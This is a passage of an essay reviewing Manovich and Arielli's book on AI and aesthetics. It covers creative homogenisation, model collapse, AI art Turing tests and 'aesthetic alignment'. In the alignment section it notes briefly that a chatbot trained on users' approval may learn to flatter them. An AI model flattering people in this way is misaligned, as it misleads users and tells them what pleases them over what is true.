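He also discusses pictures from the Midlibrary site made with the prompt "decaying peonies by Caspar David Friedrich". They have Friedrich's cool colours and dramatic atmosphere, but the lines, details and symmetrical compositions are nothing like his, and a generic rock formation appears in one corner. Manovich concludes that a model learns associations between how an artist painted and what they painted, so a style works best on subjects close to the artist's own.

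Users can make AI images less uniform by specifying the medium, lighting and colours, or by naming an artist, though a famous name mostly replaces one familiar look with another. They can also discard the clichés, or train the model further on pictures they choose, as Pereulkov did with works by unofficial Soviet artists. Manovich suggests that his own drawings might need such training. In chapter 7 he goes further, advising young artists to pick something so narrow that AI "can't quite get there" and keep exploring it.

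### What the experiments found

Manovich's trials are one experienced user's observations, without a comparison group. In *Made by and for humans?*, the book's last chapter, Arielli relies on an experiment instead. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from a language model, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative on average, but those stories were also roughly a tenth more similar to one another.

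Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in the models themselves. For *Artificial Hivemind*, they asked 25 language models 50 times each for a metaphor about time. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or a weaver. People who switch from one company's model to another's may therefore gain less variety than they expect.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects from their own cultures, with or without a model suggesting how to continue. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. This is a loss of global diversity in Manovich's sense, and a study of American writers alone could not have detected it.

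But Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) found that AI can make a collection of ideas more diverse. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, more than 800 people from over 40 countries each looked at example ideas and then thought up one of their own. The examples came from earlier participants in the same group, so any influence could build up. In some groups, a few of the examples came from ChatGPT instead, and in others many did. Showing many AI examples made the collection of ideas more diverse and made its diversity grow faster, but did not make individual ideas more creative. Showing only a few had no such effect.

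The result probably differs from Doshi and Hauser's because the AI replaced a different source of ideas. Their unassisted writers worked from their own imaginations. In the 2025 experiment, people without AI examples saw only one another's ideas, which can also make a group converge, and the model's suggestions added ideas from outside the group. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens when everyone uses the same few models for years.

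The most striking result for images comes from *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025), which reports on a loop with no people in it. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a prompt, a second model described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. Across 700 sequences of 100 rounds each, the pictures drifted towards 12 main motifs, including stormy lighthouses, night-time cities and palatial interiors, however different the first prompts were. The descriptions must be part of the cause, since a caption leaves out most of a picture and the generator fills the gaps with something common. The experiment supports Manovich's claim about substitution, but it exaggerates the effect for ordinary users, who can reject repetitive pictures.

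### Models that learn from models

The loop in that experiment did not retrain either model. Arielli is concerned about a slower loop, in which generated pictures and texts fill the web and developers then train new models on them. People call this "AI cannibalism" or, after the inbred royal dynasty, "Habsburg AI". Synthetic data, which developers generate deliberately when real data are scarce or sensitive, can add to the problem.

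Diversity can disappear even if every model copies its data faithfully. Suppose a model generates 100 pictures that, on average, match the proportions in its data. The chance that none of them shows a given jacket style with a 2% share is 0.98 to the power 100, or about 13%. If the next model learns only from those 100 pictures, a missing style cannot come back. Real training sets are vastly larger, so this would happen to much rarer things, but they could not come back either.

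Arielli cites Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), who found in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* that quality or diversity declines over successive generations of models unless each generation gets enough fresh real data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models avoided collapse when developers kept the original data and added the synthetic data to it, so collapse is a risk of careless training rather than a certainty.

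Arielli also argues that if AI ruins artists' careers, fewer people will develop new styles. Keeping old data wouldn't solve this problem, because an archive can preserve only the styles that already exist. No one knows how large this effect might be, but it depends more on how artists earn a living than on how models are trained.

He also worries about the opposite of uniformity. A system could tailor works so closely to each person's taste that no two people see the same thing. The works as a whole might then be extremely diverse while each person stayed within their own taste and had little culture in common with anyone else, so a high diversity score isn't always a good sign.

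### More music, few listeners

People already release far more music than listeners have time to hear. Arielli reports that in 2023 they uploaded more than 120,000 tracks a day to streaming services, and he asks whether anyone needs AI songs as well.

In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer says it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Upload figures alone would therefore greatly overstate how much AI music most listeners hear.

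Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so the low figure partly reflects that policy, not just listeners' taste. The figures also don't measure how varied the AI tracks are. They do show why Manovich's distinction between works and choices matters, and they give reason not to treat the large volume of AI content or the growing number of online aesthetics as evidence of what people see and hear.

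### Generic pastness

In *Platform Realism*, the media scholar Roland Meyer thinks the trouble with generated images is not only their number but that they are "inherently generic". He discusses Paragraphica, a "camera" without a lens by the artist Bjørn Karmann, which turns the time, the weather and nearby places into a prompt and generates a picture. Someone who uses it in a park on a sunny afternoon gets a picture of a park that never existed, based on how parks, afternoons and sun look in millions of captioned pictures. Meyer borrows the artist Hito Steyerl's term "mean images", in which "mean" is both the statistical average and an insult.

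He makes a related argument about history. Bibliotheca Hertziana's *Generic Pastness* (2023), the announcement of a seminar he gave in Rome, describes each new generated image as an interpolation of earlier ones. He argues that the models replace the specific details of a period with a recognisable "pastness", a word he takes from the critic Fredric Jameson. McKim's *Diffused History* (2026) applies the idea to architecture, where this pastness suits both luxury property images and reactionary city-building.

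Manovich and Meyer both say that a generator works from common patterns and doesn't paste together pieces of old pictures, but they disagree about whether the result can be new. Manovich thinks it often is, whereas Meyer treats novelty as mostly a matter of unlikely combinations, such as the Pope in a designer puffer jacket. The word "average" doesn't describe generators well, either here or in Manovich's comparison with statistics. Meyer is more convincing when he says that companies optimise their images to meet viewers' expectations. Manovich presents stereotyping mainly as a technical obstacle that skilled users can partly get around, while Meyer attributes it to the platforms that supply the pictures and the ratings. If Meyer is right, a user who writes a better prompt can improve their own images but doesn't change the default for everyone else.

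Manovich and Meyer differ most over memory. In chapter 7, Manovich imagines a painting in a small museum with no visitors, which survives in a model's training data because it hangs behind two people in a selfie. Neither human memory nor print would have preserved any of it, so he finds AI's way of forgetting "less brutal". Meyer would answer that a fragment without its date, place or maker isn't much of a memory.

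His best example is in inside-it.ch's *DSI Insights* (2026), a column about a German exhibition that used AI to picture women scientists in scenes nobody had photographed. One was Elisabeth Schiemann, a botanist and geneticist who opposed the Nazis and became a professor only at 65. The generated pictures hardly resemble the few surviving photographs of her. They show a generic young woman, with a face that suits current social media taste, dancing happily through a Berlin street. Manovich found the same kind of substitution in his own trials, where AI replaced an unusual drawing with a generic one. His remedy, further training on the surviving photographs, might correct her face, but the street and the dancing would still be invented, and visitors could not tell from the picture which parts had come from a photograph.

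## Who judges art when machines can make it and rate it?

People usually judge an artistic machine by whether they can tell its work from a person's. The idea comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test machine intelligence by having people converse with an unseen person or machine. In 2010 Margaret Boden, who studied computational creativity, suggested a version for art, which a program passes if people cannot distinguish its work from a human's or if they find as much aesthetic value in it. From 2015 to 2018, researchers at Dartmouth College ran a yearly contest of this kind for sonnets, short stories and dance music.

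### Which human should the machine match?

In chapter 2 of Manovich and Arielli's book, Manovich argues that a Turing test for art is much harder to define than it looks. In Turing's test, neither the judge nor the hidden person needs expertise, because almost any adult can hold a conversation. But most adults can't carve a face or write a string quartet. A machine that does these things is imitating a skill only some people have learned, so the tester has to decide which people to compare it with.

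Manovich considers several ways of judging art and finds a problem with each. Reputation is a fair guide in classical music, where performers, teachers and juries share criteria, but in contemporary art it may depend on which gallery shows the work. Online votes are no better as a guide. Researchers who analysed hundreds of thousands of scores on photography sites found that photographers agreed about the best and worst pictures but not about those in between. Prize competitions often charge an entry fee, which keeps many people out.

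The canon changes, so even the masterpieces of the past are less safe than they look. Manovich cites the psychologist James Cutting, who counted how often 95 art history books reproduced the Impressionists. Of about 11,600 paintings and pastels by thirteen artists, only 1,400 appeared in any of the books, and 138 appeared more than ten times. Cutting argued that decades of accidents had produced this selection, and that the 138 were not simply the best.

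Manovich also asks which century's artists AI should compete against. Artists now work with stock images, templates and filters, and can open another person's Photoshop file to see each change. Programmers who make art often start by copying someone else's code. Since about 2017, artists' ordinary tools have also included AI functions, such as automatic selection of faces, so a contest between artists and AI would partly be between two kinds of AI.

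These are good reasons to distrust any single result, but Manovich treats Boden's two criteria as one. A tester can find out whether people can tell the machine's work from a human's by using comparable human works, such as landscapes by second-year art students. The shifting canon matters when testing whether the machine's work is as good. The rarity of artistic skill isn't a problem in itself either. Few people play chess well, yet Garry Kasparov's defeat by the computer Deep Blue in 1997 was a clear result because chess has rules for who wins. Art has no agreed way to decide which work is better. Manovich seems to forget this in chapter 5, where he says that AI models work at the level of "highly competent professional" artists and writers.

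Manovich considers two alternative tests named after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote that a computer might one day compose music. In the first, from 2001, a program passes if it can repeatedly produce something, such as a story, in a way its designer can't explain. Manovich thinks this is now too easy. The designers of a large neural network can rarely explain a particular output, so a program may pass partly because it is hard to understand, and not only because its output is original.

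In the second version, from 2014, the program must make a work of a given type that meets constraints stated in ordinary language, and a referee checks that the task would be realistic for an average person. Manovich objects that an average person can't make many kinds of art without training, and that nobody could put the exact structure of a complex abstract painting into words. The second objection overstates what the test requires, since the constraints needn't describe the whole work. The bigger difficulty now is that people give an image generator roughly this test whenever they type a prompt, and it often passes.

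In the chapter abstract *Who is an Artist in AI Era?*, Manovich suggests a new kind of Turing test to evaluate creativity. The suggestion is odd because, two chapters later, he wants people to stop asking whether AI is creative.

### Noll's Mondrian and the phone camera

Manovich says that computers passed the Turing test for art long ago. His first example is an experiment by Michael Noll, published in 1966. Noll used a computer and a microfilm plotter to make a semi-random picture similar in composition to Piet Mondrian's *Composition with Lines* (1917). He showed reproductions of both to 100 people and asked which one the computer had made and which they preferred. Only 28% identified the computer's picture, and 59% preferred it.

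Guessing would have given about 50% on the first question, typically varying by about 5 points with 100 people, so 28% is far too low to be guesswork. The viewers could evidently see a difference between the pictures, but most drew the wrong conclusion from it. Perhaps they expected a computer's picture to be tidier than a painter's. The preference is much less certain, since 59% is only 9 points from an even split, less than twice the typical variation.

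Manovich also objects that the viewers saw a black-and-white drawing made after the painting, not a colour reproduction. This probably matters less than he implies, because the painting consists of short black lines on a pale ground. But the viewers also couldn't see its size or the texture of the paint, and they compared only one pair of pictures. The experiment shows that a program could imitate the layout of one unusually simple Mondrian. Arielli goes too far in chapter 3 when he says that the public found the computer's Mondrians more pleasing than the actual canvases.

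Manovich's other example is the phone. He finds most of his photos from the early 2010s unusable, but by about 2020 it had become difficult to take a bad one. A phone can take several pictures in an instant, select the best-exposed parts of each and combine them. With his more expensive camera, which lacks this software, he often fails after minutes of trying different settings. He concludes that every photo he takes with his phone passes the Turing test, and that the phone does much better than any human.

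In this example, Manovich asks whether the result is useful instead of whether people can tell a machine's work from a person's. That may well be the better question for a tool, but a pocket calculator would also pass a test of usefulness. He also compares the phone's photos with his own, not with those of a professional who knows how to use the other camera, and an evenly exposed photo can still be dull.

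In chapter 3, Arielli proposes three other goals for a test. A machine might make things that people rank above human work, whether or not they look human-made. It might produce something new, or behave in ways its programmers did not expect. He admits that the last two depend partly on the observer, because people tend to call a process creative when they don't know how it works. The first can be measured by asking people which works they prefer without telling them who made each one.

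### Fifty pictures

In the autumn of 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed readers 50 pictures, 24 made by people and 26 by image generators, and asked whether a person or a machine had made each one. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of all 11,123 participants. The median score was 60%, against 50% for guessing. Other tests have given similar figures. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) mentions one in which 120 participants were right 62% of the time.

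People's mistakes varied with the style of the picture. According to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, most people thought every Impressionist picture was human work except a village scene by Paul Gauguin, which was the only one a human had made. Given an equal mix of human and AI pictures, readers would have called about 75% of those in nineteenth-century styles human, compared with 31% of digital art. As in Noll's experiment, people had firm ideas about what machine art looks like and misjudged pictures because of them.

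The two best-liked pictures were both by AI. This doesn't mean that AI art in general is as good as human art, because people who make AI art submitted the AI pictures and presumably chose good ones. The generators date from 2024, and people would probably find pictures from today's generators harder to detect.

Chen and colleagues were more interested in how liking a picture relates to believing that a person made it. Of the 9,152 people who also judged whether their favourite picture was made by a person or by AI, 76.6% thought a person had made it. Other people thought so of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. The pattern held for all 50 pictures and was about as strong for AI favourites as for human ones. Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, not far below the 52% expected from random choice. In every group, from the most hostile to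 the most favourable, between a third and two fifths of people had an AI favourite that they believed a person had made.

There are at least two explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker. The blog asked for the favourite last, so some readers may have chosen from the pictures they had already decided were human. To check this, Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say "human", although they rated the AI poems higher on average. So the order of the questions can't be the whole explanation, but the data don't show whether the enjoyment or the belief in a human maker comes first.

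The same assumptions cause trouble in competitions. Arielli describes four cases in chapter 9. Jason Allen won a prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with a Midjourney image. In 2023 Boris Eldagsen won a Sony photography award with a picture, then revealed that it was AI-generated and refused the prize. Miles Astray won third place in a category for AI images with a real photograph of a flamingo. A local contest in Australia disqualified Suzi Dougherty's real fashion photograph because the organiser thought it looked "too perfect" to be human work.

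Arielli expects people to respond by leaving visible flaws in their work, and writers to avoid words such as "delve". This can't work for long, since a machine can also add flaws, just as a chess program can play below its strength. He thinks people may eventually have to rely on certificates of origin or stop asking who made a thing.

### Why people want an author

Whether people can stop asking about a work's maker depends on what they get from the work. In chapter 3, Arielli divides aesthetic objects roughly into two kinds. People enjoy a ringtone, a wallpaper pattern or a well-shaped cup without wondering what its maker meant. With a novel, a moving song or a painting full of symbols, they feel they are in contact with someone. They find meaning in such a work only if they can attribute it to a mind, and they are reluctant to do this for a program.

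Arielli's most convincing examples are works with little to look at. If a museum found a lost piece by Duchamp that was just a lump of wood, critics would write about it at length, but they would ignore the same lump in a shed. A robot arm with a knife could cut a canvas exactly as Lucio Fontana did. Duchamp's name connects the wood with a body of ideas, and those ideas are much of what people admire, so Arielli doesn't think such examples expose modern art as a fraud.

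But an author need not be real. Literary theorists distinguish the person who wrote a text from the "implied author", the personality that readers construct from its style. Someone who writes a fake Victorian novel today creates a Victorian narrator who never existed. A language model's text has an implied author too, and readers can respond to that author even when they know how the text was made. Fans of the virtual pop star Hatsune Miku go to her concerts and buy her merchandise. Arielli thinks they may love her because she is openly fake, so no real person gets in the way of what they imagine. He compares them with Pygmalion, the sculptor in Greek myth who fell in love with his own statue.

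The blog test fits this account fairly well, since people who liked a generated picture tended to attribute it to a human. It doesn't show how they react when they learn that AI made it. Chen and colleagues cite many experiments in which people liked a painting less if they were told that AI, rather than a person, had made it. Hatsune Miku's fans have always known what she is, so they have nothing to be disappointed about. Someone who has been moved by what seemed like another person's grief may feel cheated, and a fictional author will not make up for that.

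### Predicting the audience

If people's judgements are this unreliable about who made a work, they still determine whether anyone likes it, and software can learn to predict them. In chapter 1 Arielli sorts the uses of AI in aesthetics by two questions. Does the system deal with works or with people's responses, and does it analyse them or generate new ones? He illustrates the four combinations with J.S. Bach:

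| | Analysis | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Find the melodic patterns typical of Bach in his complete works | Compose new pieces in his style, as the program DeepBach did in 2016 |
| Subjects | Record which features of the music listeners prefer | Predict how listeners would judge a new piece, without asking them |

The bottom right-hand corner is the least familiar. Arielli calls it "generating subjects", meaning simulating an audience. Suppose a program has written a thousand chorales in the style of Bach. Now a musician has to listen to them and pick the good ones, as a composer did in 2019 when an AI system completed Schubert's "Unfinished" Symphony. A second program trained on listeners' ratings could make the selection instead. If listeners disagreed too much for one model, the developers could sort them into groups and build a model for each.

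Artificial judgement is a model's prediction of how people would rate a work, used in place of asking them. The model is trained by supervised learning, with scores as the labels. In chapter 9, Arielli mentions Google's Neural Image Assessment, a 2017 network trained on collections such as one of more than 255,000 photographs rated by amateur photographers. Image banks use similar scores to decide which pictures to show first. Developers have also used such scores to choose training pictures, so artificial judgement already influences what image generators make.

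People have to supply the scores, and Arielli doubts that aesthetics has a single "ground truth", the AI term for the correct answers against which developers check a model. If half the raters give a sunset 9 out of 10 and the other half find it kitsch and give it 2, it averages 5.5. A picture that half rate 5 and half rate 6 has the same average. Google's network predicts the spread of scores as well as the average, so it can distinguish the two pictures, but it doesn't show who dislikes the sunset or why. Arielli thinks a good model would need this information, because people often call something bad taste partly to set themselves apart from those who like it.

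Developers also have to decide what to measure. Someone may watch action films every week and still think the arthouse films they rarely watch are better. Or they may consider a song a masterpiece but not want to hear it again today. Plays and clicks record what people consume, and Arielli warns that this is not the same as what they value. Value judgements are also usually more stable, since they don't change with mood.

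Asking people directly avoids part of this problem. Arielli describes a 2014 study in which 284 people judged whether 3,800 six-second videos from the platform Vine were creative, and agreed with one another 84% of the time on average. A program could then predict their verdicts with 77% accuracy from measurable features of composition and photographic technique alone, and with 73% accuracy from the content of the scene. But a six-second video leaves little room for disagreement about meaning.

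Both kinds of data also go out of date as soon as tastes change. An artificial judge trained on photographs from 2010 would presumably give lower ratings to styles that became fashionable later. Human critics also judge new work by older tastes, but they can change their minds without being retrained.

### Aesthetic alignment

Arielli calls the general problem aesthetic alignment, meaning how far machine-made works and machine judgements fit human aesthetic values. In chapter 9 he says developers must tune AI systems to human sensitivity, allowing for differences between people and cultures and changes in taste over time. He is not sure digital data can ever be enough for this. Following the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people perceive the world by interacting with it through their bodies, he suggests that a fully aligned system might need a body and perhaps aesthetic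 goals of its own.

He also thinks a system can be too well aligned. A music program that followed average preferences would produce pop songs with the usual verses and choruses. One that ignored them might write something like Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music, which only a minority of trained listeners enjoy, or music that no human could follow. Arielli suggests a complexity setting, or simplified versions for people, just as a chess program can play at a beginner's level.

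Alignment usually means making AI systems act as people intend. As with aesthetic judgement, developers want something that nobody can write down as a rule, so they train the system on people's reactions and hope these are a good enough substitute. A recommendation system that maximises viewing time may serve people's habits and neglect what they value, and a chatbot trained on users' approval may learn to flatter them. In both cases, developers also have to decide whose reactions count. Some failures belong to both problems. For example, Manovich asked a generator for something unusual and got a well-composed cliché.

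The analogy fails when people disagree. Two people with opposite tastes can each listen to the music they like, and a culture is probably better for containing both, but they can't both get their way when they disagree about whether an AI system may read one another's email. Surprise is also desirable in art much more often than in an AI agent's behaviour. Arielli says that interesting art often appears when a work violates average expectations, but few people want software with access to their bank account to behave unexpectedly. A listener can turn off a boring song, whereas a serious failure of alignment in the usual sense may be impossible to undo.

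Aesthetic alignment does become more serious if people adapt to machines. Arielli notes that musicians already write tracks to suit streaming platforms, and that other creators adjust their work to rank well in algorithms. Training a model on that work will confirm its existing preferences. He also sees an advantage, since people may experiment more freely with clothes or rough drafts in front of a machine because they don't expect it to think less of them. This is plausible for a private experiment, but not when the machine's score determines whether anyone else will see the result.

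### What would be left for people?

Manovich ends chapter 2 by setting the tests aside, because he thinks any harder test would be meaningful only for a while. He asks instead whether making art is "still meaningful or even necessary" once AI does it as well as people or better. He suggests that art may have served its purpose in human evolution and may gradually give way to activities that nobody can yet imagine.

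Manovich had asked a broader version of the question in *AI Aesthetics*: if AI takes over all creative and knowledge work, "What will be the purpose of our existence?" He imagines people watching endless AI films and riding in driverless cars around AI-designed cities. Modern thinkers had often hoped that machines would do the dull work and leave people free to play and make art. The artist Constant designed an imaginary city, New Babylon, on this principle. Manovich replies that if the automation of culture continues, machines will also play and make art.

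This would follow only if people made art because someone needed the results. Computers have played better chess than the world champion since 1997, and people still play chess. Arielli allows in chapter 9 that people may go on writing and painting because they enjoy it, and he expects a market for human-made works like the one for handmade pottery. This reasonably explains why people would keep making art, but not how they would earn a living from it. Most illustrators are paid for the picture, and a small market for handmade goods won't employ all of them.

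Manovich raises a different worry about cities. Architects already use algorithms in design, and he imagines that people might one day let computers plan every detail of a city, including its buildings, landscaping and traffic. He asks whether anyone could then stop the city from regulating its residents' lives "in the name of progress and human happiness". He compares such a city with the ideal communities of earlier European utopias, Le Corbusier's plans of the 1920s and the films *Alphaville* and *Playtime*.

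The danger Manovich describes predates AI, since Le Corbusier and the utopians were human planners. He seems to fear any single plan for happiness that residents cannot refuse. AI could make this worse. Residents can reject an architect's proposal before anyone builds it, but a system that manages traffic makes new decisions every minute, and few people would know which ones to object to. This brings his concern close to alignment in the usual sense, because the city might work exactly as its designers intended and still be oppressive.

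Manovich doesn't say who should approve such a system or be able to overrule it. He also doesn't discuss copyright, AI regulation or catastrophic risk in *AI Aesthetics* or in chapter 2. Arielli touches on copyright. He notes in chapter 3 that the law doesn't protect a musician's or painter's style from imitation, and in chapter 9 he mentions the controversy over using people's work to train systems that are ultimately meant to make that work unnecessary.
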